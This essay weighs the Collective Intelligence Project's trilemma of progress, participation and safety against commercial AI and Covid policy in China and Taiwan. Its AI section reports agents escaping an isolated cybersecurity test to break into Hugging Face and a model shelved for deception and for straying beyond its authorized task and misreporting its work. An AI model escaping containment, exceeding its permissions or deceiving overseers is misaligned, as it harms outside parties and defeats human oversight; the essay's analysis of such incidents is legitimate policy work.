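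The founders don't explain why the three unnamed sacrifices should be rarer, and there are plausible examples of them in commercial AI. One of the three, sacrificing participation for progress, appears in the Collective Intelligence Project's own PDF, but only in the table of contents. This looks like an editing mistake, since the body text agrees with the website, but governments could do what either version describes.

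The gaps matter when someone sorts real cases. If a committee of experts halts research, that is not shared stagnation, because the public has gained no power. Someone with only three categories might still call it that and blame participation for the lost progress. Even six categories don't cover every case. A secret weapons program, for example, can sacrifice both safety and participation for progress.

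### A toy example

Suppose a country is deciding how to handle a new medical technology and scores each option from 0 to 10 on progress, participation and safety. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Progress | Participation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret trials | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Open trials with an early public panel | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Fast approval | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Public vote on every use | 4 | 8 | 7 |
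| Long expert review | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The country starts with secret trials, so doctors don't learn from one another's failures and patients distrust the results. Opening the trials and consulting a panel raises all three scores by two points. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that helps on some counts and hurts on none. An official who rejected the panel because they believed participation always reduces progress would be making the mistake that CIP describes.

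Once the country has open trials, the same official would have a point. A public vote on every use raises participation by three points but lowers progress by two. Fast approval raises progress by two points but lowers participation by one and safety by two. Long expert review raises safety by two points but lowers progress and participation by one each. No policy the country knows of would now improve one of the three without worsening another.

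CIP's research program amounts to a search for policies not yet on the list. If someone invented a way to consult thousands of patients quickly, and it scored 7 for progress, 6 for participation and 8 for safety, it would beat open trials on all three. But fast approval would still offer more progress, the public vote more participation, and expert review more safety. A successful invention therefore extends the limit of what policies can achieve, but trade-offs remain.

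The new policy "secures all three" if the pass mark for each good is 6, but not if it is 8. CIP has not set a pass mark. Real governments also have no table of scores showing whether they have reached the limit, so they have to compare a policy with the alternatives that were available at the time.

### Access, input and control

A single score for participation hides a further problem, because access, input and control can move in opposite directions.

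*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which Siddarth co-wrote, distinguishes four things people mean by democratizing AI: having more people use it, help develop it, share its profits, or influence how it is governed. The paper treats the first three as forms of access, which it says are "not inherently good". An AI tool for discovering drugs, for example, is directly useful to fairly few researchers, but other people could use it to design toxins. A society could restrict the tool and still make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them.

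In their view, democratic governance takes precedence over the other three meanings, because the people affected should decide how much access there is. Those people may choose less access, as societies have with certain medicines and nuclear weapons. A vote to restrict a technology reduces access but is also an exercise of control, so calling it simply a loss of participation is misleading.

Seger and colleagues do not separate input from control, but the Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues does. They illustrate it with rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people:

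- At level 0, the company or government writes the rules alone.
- At level 1, a democratic process makes recommendations, which the authority interprets as it likes.
- At level 2, the process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- At level 3, the rules are binding, provided they are feasible and within the agreed scope.
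- At level 4, binding processes start automatically when a set condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model.
- At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Level 1 is input, level 2 falls between input and control, and real control begins at level 3. One organization can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which the authors place at level 4, but its advice on broader policy is only at level 1. The board was also not designed to represent the public, so a company's managers can lose power without ordinary people gaining it.

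Each form of participation can conflict with progress or safety in a different way. Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse a technology, though it may also help outsiders find its flaws. Gathering input takes some time and money, but a company can ignore the input when it is inconvenient, so it rarely forces a hard choice. Participants with control can stop a project altogether. An experiment that combines input with rapid progress is therefore only weak evidence that control would be as compatible with rapid progress.

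### Is participation good in itself?

CIP's founders defend participation both as a matter of justice and as a way to make better decisions. If it were only a way to make better decisions, a society that excluded the public but achieved the same progress and safety would have lost nothing, and the trilemma would be a dilemma between progress and safety. Excluding people is still a loss in that society if participation is also good in itself.

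In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in governing AI. Himmelreich objects that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

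*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the objection about legitimacy in more detail. Participation is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Himmelreich would accept that it is justified where power coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a shared system of cooperation, but he thinks AI adds nothing new in any of these respects. For example, if a court uses an algorithm, the court already had the coercive power.

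Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that the costs are high, and would involve representative groups rather than everyone. But they argue that AI does coerce people, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody can opt out. This stretches the word "coerce", since people can't easily opt out of electricity either, and few would say it coerces them. Their stronger reply is that the people who design a system build values into it, for example when they choose a definition of fairness, so it is artificial to attribute all its effects to the institution that uses it.

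Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, add that social networks and search engines have such pervasive effects only because of their algorithms, and that no equally powerful institution existed beforehand to take the blame. They also point to Dutch municipalities, where civil servants have developed algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Himmelreich worries that marginalized people lack the time and money to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that organizers can pay participants and find other ways to represent people who can't take part.

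Wielinga and Buijsman mainly argue that being heard matters even if it does not improve the outcome. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer. People did think it was fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants may simply have realized that the division was already the best available. The experiment measured whether people *felt* that the process was fair, and a company could produce that feeling without giving up any power.

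Supporters of participation disagree about who should organize it. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens must be able to deliberate on how AI systems use data, what goals the systems pursue and how people can seek redress, because AI affects matters such as loans and university admissions. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes participation as a useful tool but warns that exercises run by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". This warning is close to Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions, and it is awkward for CIP, which has run several of its projects with AI companies.

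In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider who should choose the values that AI systems follow. One argument for asking the public rather than experts in ethics is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the larger majority is right about 2% of the time. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently, which they seldom do, and it applies equally well to a panel of experts. Finally, it assumes that there is a right answer, but uncertainty about right answers in ethics is a main reason for consulting the public.

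The authors also examine the argument that experts who choose an AI system's values would be coercing its users. Its supporters have to show four things:

- AI systems can coerce people through the values built into them.
- This coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic decision would justify it.
- Experts could not avoid the problem in some other way.

None of these is easy to show. An AI assistant that refuses to order meat does not coerce anyone who can switch to another assistant or go to a shop. Democratic procedures rest on their own values, such as equality among voters, which some people may reject. Experts could prevent much of the coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several differently designed systems. Steingrüber and Baum favor a mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against monopoly.

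If people could choose among personal assistants, the case for public control over them would be weaker, because access to alternatives would meet much of the need for it. Choice would not help a defendant whose judge consults an algorithm, or someone harmed by a system that other people chose to use. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest moral case for democratic decisions in situations like these, where a decision affects third parties who can't reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of the process.

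## Commercial AI since 2023: progress at the expense of safety?

The whitepaper lists startups building artificial general intelligence among its examples of capitalist acceleration, so commercial AI ought to fit that category easily. To fit, the companies must be making fast progress while the public takes part mainly by buying and investing. They must also have given up safety they could have had by moving more slowly. Speed alone doesn't prove that they gave up safety, because a fast company may still be as careful as anyone knows how to be.

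### Fast progress and a billion users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026.

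Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test in which Astra found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. All of this counts as progress under the whitepaper's definition. But the skill that helps a defender repair a program also helps an attacker break into it, so a company that makes this kind of progress needs stronger safeguards just to stay as safe as before.

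Participation has mostly meant access. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discusses whether having a billion users is a disadvantage for OpenAI. Those users can compare products and switch. Investors decide which companies can afford to build the next model, but their influence depends on how much money they have. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, reports that the largest cloud companies will spend an estimated $700 billion on new infrastructure this year.

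Stanger argues that users have "no exit and no voice". They lose the history that makes a system useful to them if they switch to a rival company, and they have no part in setting the system's rules. "No exit" is too strong, because people do switch despite this loss. The complaint about voice is more convincing. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to offer its most capable model only to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger grants that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that one private firm made it without any public deliberation.

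OpenAI's leaders accept part of this criticism. According to Tech2, the company's published principles state that wider access is not enough and that governance must also reflect broader participation. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI's chief executive worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI, leaving nobody else with a say. Apart from some public-input exercises, the companies still make the main decisions themselves.

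### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a report on the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the nonprofits' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not enough to determine whether OpenAI was careless.

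California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

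OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major companies, according to The Decoder. These incidents help OpenAI against the charge that it was unusually reckless, but not against the charge of capitalist acceleration, which concerns how a whole market behaves. But a shared failure could also mean that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents, in which case the companies were not giving up safety they could have had.

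OpenAI's account suggests that the test could have been safer. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced those safeguards to measure the full extent of the cyber risk. That is a safety purpose, since a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how dangerous it would be in the wrong hands. The weak point was the containment around the test. OpenAI later added better isolation, network controls and monitoring. eWeek puts the extra computing needed during development at 20%, a real but modest increase for a company trying to prevent its agents from attacking outsiders.

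### Holding models back

The companies have also slowed down at times, which doesn't fit a simple account of growth above all else, and some of the pressure to do so came from outside. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, before the break-in, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. After the break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company. *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (City & State PA, 2026) reports the view of one member, Pennsylvania attorney general Dave Sunday, that innovation can't come at the expense of public safety.

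OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the biggest on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, but at first only a small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities.

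By OpenAI's measurements, Astra was both more capable and safer than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set a trap based on the hardest tasks from the test that led to the break-in. With its usual safeguards off, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But Greenblatt attributes most of the activity in the July attack to another internal model, which the comparison leaves out, and only about 5% to Sol.

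The next version showed that safety does not always improve with capability. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized task and reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

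OpenAI's decision to give up a nearly finished product is the best evidence against capitalist acceleration. However, the decision slowed progress only a little. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so customers waited weeks for a better product.

Both companies have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found this pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI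 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreement to valuable investigations by credible partners. Evaluators can embarrass a company by publishing what they find, which is useful for safety but informs the public without giving it a say in the company's decisions.

### Does competition explain it?

The usual explanation for unsafe haste is that a company loses out if it slows down alone. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both slow down and 6 if both race. If only one races, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. Each company earns more by racing, whether its rival slows down (12 rather than 10) or races (6 rather than 2). So both race and earn 6 each, though each would earn 10 if both slowed down.

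In this example, the companies can end up racing without anyone believing anything false. The whitepaper's explanation, by contrast, depends on people wrongly assuming that progress, participation and safety conflict. The heads of both companies could agree that a slower and safer industry would be better for everyone, and still race. A better way to find out what the public wants would change their decision only if it led to a rule that bound both companies.

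Industry leaders often describe their position in these terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favored trying to slow down if other countries did. Anthropic called for a global pause in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and it wants shared rules for all developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These statements fit the example, but they are easy to make, because a promise to stop if everyone else stops requires nothing of a company until the others do.

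Competition has not always worked against safety, either. Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise on evaluators as a response to Anthropic's, so in that case each company had a reason to look at least as careful as the other. OpenAI also paused in the summer without waiting for its rivals. If California is right that OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped, competition is a poor explanation for it. A break-in, a lawsuit and two weeks of lost training are bad for business, so even a company that cared only about profit had reason to watch its agents more closely.

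Overconfidence probably caused more of the immediate damage in July than competition did. OpenAI relied on a test environment to contain agents that turned out to be good at escaping it. Competition better explains why companies were building such agents so quickly, and why their leaders now ask for rules that would apply to everyone.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a rule of that kind, but a far stricter one than the companies propose. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3, 2026, would give up progress for safety, a sacrifice missing from the whitepaper's three failure modes. It has not become law. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

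- ban anyone from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules for reviewing models;
- have that agency monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence;
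- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The sponsors' main reason for proposing a ban on artificial superintelligence is that companies are losing control of their systems, and their leading example is the Hugging Face attack. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, also quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor them. That claim was too sweeping, since OpenAI had described its two-week pause two days earlier. But the pause was brief, and OpenAI alone decided when to end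 it.

One objection is that the definition is too broad. In November, the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The wording supports that reading, because "a broad range of domains or tasks" could describe GPT-6 Astra as well as a far more powerful future system. If so, Americans would lose tools they already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

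An American law also would not stop developers abroad. The sponsors propose diplomacy and export controls for this, which would take time and might fail. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, citing scientific discovery, medical treatments and defense against cyberattacks. A ban that delayed a cure or left software unprotected would reduce safety as well as slow progress. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. They would let those limits change as confidence in safety grows, whereas the bill's ban is permanent.

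Sanders also presents the bill as a gain for participation, because it would take the future of humanity away from a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Elected legislators would make a decision that companies now make, but most of the power would then pass to a federal agency and its expert advisers, and the summary gives ordinary citizens no further role. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called the bill's prospects unclear when the sponsors announced it.

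### Models anyone can download

Some developers instead give up safety for participation by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, study it or train it further. This addresses much of Stanger's complaint about exit, because a company can't change the terms or take the model away. OpenAI has itself argued that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed.

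A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to correct a mistake. OpenAI can shelve a model, restrict its best cyber abilities to approved testers, watch for misuse and stop an agent in the middle of a task only because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Stanger argues that a system this powerful can't be open, anonymous and safe for everyone at once, and would make people prove who they are before they use its most dangerous capabilities, but nobody can enforce that requirement on weights that people have already downloaded.

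How much this matters depends on how far such models trail the best closed ones. If the gap were six months, for example, anyone could download a model with Astra's September 2026 abilities by March 2027.

Any delay helps defenders, who can use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window". But once downloadable models catch up, a closed lab gains little by withholding a dangerous capability. An American ban would also achieve little if developers beyond the reach of American law kept publishing weights.

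### Would the public choose this?

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. This suggests that the market is not giving people the pace they want.

Many people use a technology whose pace worries them, and they can do so without contradiction. Someone who wants every company to slow down gains nothing by giving up a chatbot alone, and may lose out to colleagues who keep theirs. Buying a product therefore shows which one a person prefers, but almost nothing about how fast they want the industry to move. Participation through the market doesn't work even as a way of gathering input on that question.

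The poll result suggests that most Americans would accept some loss of speed, and the measures OpenAI took after July show that a company can gain a good deal of safety for a fairly small loss. But the result doesn't show that most Americans want a ban. A person might find the pace too fast because of jobs, schools or the risk of losing control, and each worry calls for a different remedy. People might also change their minds if slowing down meant waiting longer for a medical treatment.

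The fairest comparison is therefore with how the same companies would have done if they had contained and monitored their agents before July 2026 as carefully as OpenAI did afterwards. Progress would have been slightly slower but still very fast. Safety would have been better, and Hugging Face would probably have escaped the attack. Participation would have been about the same, with wide access and little public control. By that standard, OpenAI sacrificed safety for progress, as the whitepaper predicts in its first failure mode. However, it gained little progress by doing so and has since given up some of that gain.

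## Covid-19 in China and Taiwan: safety at the expense of participation?

CIP's founders gave two examples of authoritarian technocracy: Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis and China's response to Covid-19. Bostrom's hypothesis is only an argument, but China's government actually monitored and confined people on an enormous scale to keep them safe.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than wisdom.

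Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose physicists had discovered instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass, or kept the discovery secret for long, because other scientists would have made it too.

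According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

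- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every serious crime.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive few, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each could destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still leave more than 80 cities in ruins. Threats of punishment would not deter such people. Making them rarer would help less than one might expect, because a future weapon might need only one willing user.

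The remaining option is to stop people before they act, as in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behavior, and officers intervene. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since an attacker could work from any country that refused, and some global authority would also have to stop states from using such weapons on one another.

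In its whitepaper, the Collective Intelligence Project treats Bostrom's argument as advocacy of total global surveillance, which overstates his position. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He describes his argument as a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He offers "no judgment" on the overall balance.

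In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author disagrees and says that Bostrom "explicitly advocates" worldwide surveillance if the urn contains black balls of this kind. The reply cites Bostrom's statement that civilization "would need" such a system to have a general defense against them. But a person can believe that only surveillance would work and still think its harms too great to accept. Bostrom is not neutral, since he suggests that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, but he does not recommend surveillance.

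He also leaves open who would be in charge. He expects that the public would strongly support such a system after the loss of a few cities, so voters might choose it. They would lose their privacy but, at first, keep their control over the government. The more doubtful assumption is that a state that can see what everyone does will also make good decisions, and China's experience is relevant to that assumption.

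### Zero-Covid while it lasted

From January 2020 to December 2022, China tried to eliminate the virus within its borders. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main measures: compulsory masks, contact tracing, isolation of patients, quarantine for anyone exposed and for travelers from abroad, and mass testing and lockdowns wherever cases appeared. The authorities used codes on people's phones to help enforce the rules.

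For two years this worked well. By mid-2022 China had officially lost fewer than 6,000 people to Covid, according to *After Zero-Covid* (Xian Huang, 2023). Official figures may be too low, but *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) found no sign of a large number of uncounted deaths. It used web searches for terms such as "cremation" and "obituary", which had tracked deaths before the pandemic, to estimate that 1.48 million fewer people than normal died between January 2020 and November 2022. Keeping Covid out cannot push deaths below normal, so if the estimate is right, the restrictions must also have prevented deaths from other causes. China's economy grew by about 2% in 2020, when most large economies shrank, and by more than 8% in 2021.

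The Omicron variant spread too easily for these methods. When it reached Shanghai in March 2022, city officials first tried 48-hour restrictions and testing in individual neighborhoods. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) describes how this failed and how the city, under pressure from Beijing, imposed a long lockdown that left residents short of food. In May, President Xi Jinping told the party to fight any attempt to question the policy. Economic growth fell from 4.8% in the first quarter of 2022 to almost nothing in the second, according to *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023).

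On November 24, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed at least ten people. TIME reported that many people blamed pandemic controls for trapping the residents, which officials denied. Protests spread to 21 provinces and more than 200 campuses, and some protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. On December 7, the government abandoned zero-Covid.

Analysts disagree about how much the protests mattered. Yanzhong Huang, a global health expert, told TIME that the reversal could be seen as a victory for "people power". In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Communist Party newspaper, calls them a major factor in the speed of the change. Pei thinks that the protests made a gradual exit sudden, but that the economic cost and the spread of Omicron mattered more.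 Xi also had less to lose by changing course after securing a third term at a party congress in October.

If Pei is right, public pressure probably raised the immediate death toll, because a slower exit would have left more time to vaccinate people. This is some evidence for the technocrats' fear that participation is dangerous. But people protested because they had few other ways to object, and the government had already let most of a year go by without preparing.

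### The deaths afterwards

Surveillance by China's disease control agency suggests that the virus infected about nine in ten people between mid-December and mid-January. The agency confirmed about 81,000 deaths, all in hospitals. Fung and colleagues found four peer-reviewed estimates of national excess deaths, the number above normal.

| Evidence | Who and when | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches about funerals | Everyone, December to February | 0.71 million |
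| Obituaries from academic institutions | City residents, December to January | 0.92 million |
| A survey asking about deaths in the family | Everyone, December to January | 1.35 million |
| Obituaries from three universities, combined with web searches | People aged 30 and over, December to January | 1.87 million |

Huang, Li and Yin give the lowest estimate. The highest, from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has a margin of error from 0.71 to 4.43 million. The two teams disagree about both how many people died and how many deaths were expected. Huang, Li and Yin compare 2.9 million deaths over three months with an expected 2.2 million, while Xiao and colleagues compare 3.2 million over two months with an expected 1.3 million.

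Fung and colleagues rate all four estimates as having a high risk of bias, because none of the researchers had national death records. Official records from one district of Shanghai show that deaths rose to about 2.7 times the expected number. This supports the view that the hospital count missed most of the deaths, but data from one district isn't enough to determine the national total.

The range of 0.71 to 1.87 million deaths is roughly 50 to 130 per 100,000 people. The United States recorded more than 300 Covid deaths per 100,000 by the end of 2022, a rate that would have killed over four million people in China. So even with its disastrous ending, zero-Covid probably saved many lives compared with letting the virus spread in 2020, before vaccines existed. But the ending could have been much less deadly, and the critics' argument is about why it wasn't.

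### Why the state was unprepared

CIP's founders argue against central planning by citing the economic calculation problem, which is that knowledge is too scattered for a planner to collect. Pei describes a different problem, in which people know what is wrong but are afraid to act on it or pass it on. Thornton reports that by May 2022 the party had punished over 4,000 local officials in connection with outbreaks. After Xi ruled out any change of policy, few officials stocked up on fever medicine, added hospital beds or pressed harder to vaccinate the elderly, because they might have seemed to doubt him.

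Fear also made Beijing's instructions hard for local officials to interpret. In November the government relaxed some rules, but most local officials tightened their controls to be safe, because they remembered Xi's defense of zero-Covid the month before, according to The Diplomat (2023). After the next changes in December, they rushed to reopen for fear of being left behind, according to ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID*. Pei (2022) pointed out that the party also failed to foresee the protests, despite its huge surveillance apparatus. This is a problem for Bostrom's Panopticon, since a state can track where people go without learning what they think of its policies.

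Yet the worst failure, the low vaccination of the elderly, happened even though the government knew the danger. *Achilles' heel* (Deng and Grépin, 2024) reports that only 50.7% of people over 80 had received even a first dose by July 2022. At an official press conference in November 2021, the head of the government's vaccine task force had warned that many older people could fall severely ill or die once controls ended. In May 2022, *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted about 52 million unvaccinated people aged 60 and over and projected 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread unchecked.

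Several ordinary mistakes contributed. China vaccinated workers first, partly because its trials had included few older people (only 612 of the 40,411 participants in one large trial were over 60). *COVID‐19 vaccine hesitancy of older people in China* describes how early guidelines were vague about chronic illness, so vaccinators turned some older people away. China's success in containing the virus then made vaccination seem less urgent, because people had little chance of catching it.

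The government was also surprisingly gentle about vaccination. It confined whole cities to their homes but kept vaccination voluntary in principle and offered older people cash and groceries, while Italy and Greece, both democracies, made vaccination compulsory for older people. Some local officials did use pressure to meet their targets, and Deng and Grépin mention reports of new vaccination records for people who had already died. The critics' theory predicts such false records when officials fear missing a target. But more coercion to vaccinate older people might have saved lives, which the theory does not predict.

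"Technocracy" poorly describes the last year of China's zero-Covid policy. Health professionals urged the government to prepare for reopening, but it did not. It also declined to approve foreign mRNA vaccines for the general public. In July 2022, the party's leadership said the costs of zero-Covid should be judged in political terms. Because experts were not in charge by then, the case is better evidence against unaccountable rule than against rule by experts.

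### Taiwan

People often cite Taiwan as a society that had safety, participation and progress at once. *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) traces Taiwan's policies from start to finish. Taiwan activated a central command center on January 20, 2020, one day before it detected its first imported case. It soon restricted entry, quarantined all arrivals for 14 days and rationed masks through pharmacies, using health insurance cards, but it never imposed a national lockdown.

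Volunteer programmers built online maps of where masks were in stock, the government published pharmacies' supplies as open data, and other volunteers turned the data into more maps and apps. These tools saved people pointless trips and made it easy to see whether distribution was fair. But the command center, not the volunteers, decided how many masks each person could buy and who could enter the country, and the government fined people for spreading misinformation. Taiwan's citizens had good access to information and could criticize their leaders and vote them out, but they had little direct control over pandemic policy.

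Taiwan also used surveillance. Its "electronic fence" used phone signals to check that people in quarantine stayed at home, and those who broke quarantine could be fined up to a million Taiwan dollars, or about $33,000. This raised concerns about privacy. Unlike Bostrom's Panopticon, however, the fence tracked people only while they were in quarantine. Businesses that collected visitors' details for contact tracing could also keep them for no more than 28 days.

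Taiwan's early results were excellent. It recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020 and about 850 by the end of 2021. Its economy grew by about 3% in 2020 and more than 6% in 2021, helped by strong demand for its computer chips.

Then Taiwan made some of the same mistakes as China. Vaccines arrived late, and most people did not get a first dose until after the summer of 2021. When the government eased its restrictions in spring 2022, it had no clear plan for the transition, and Omicron overwhelmed the health system. Most of those who died were old. Hsieh and colleagues also criticize the government for not keeping its figures on vaccinations, cases and deaths on an open platform throughout the pandemic, even though Taiwan is famous for open data.

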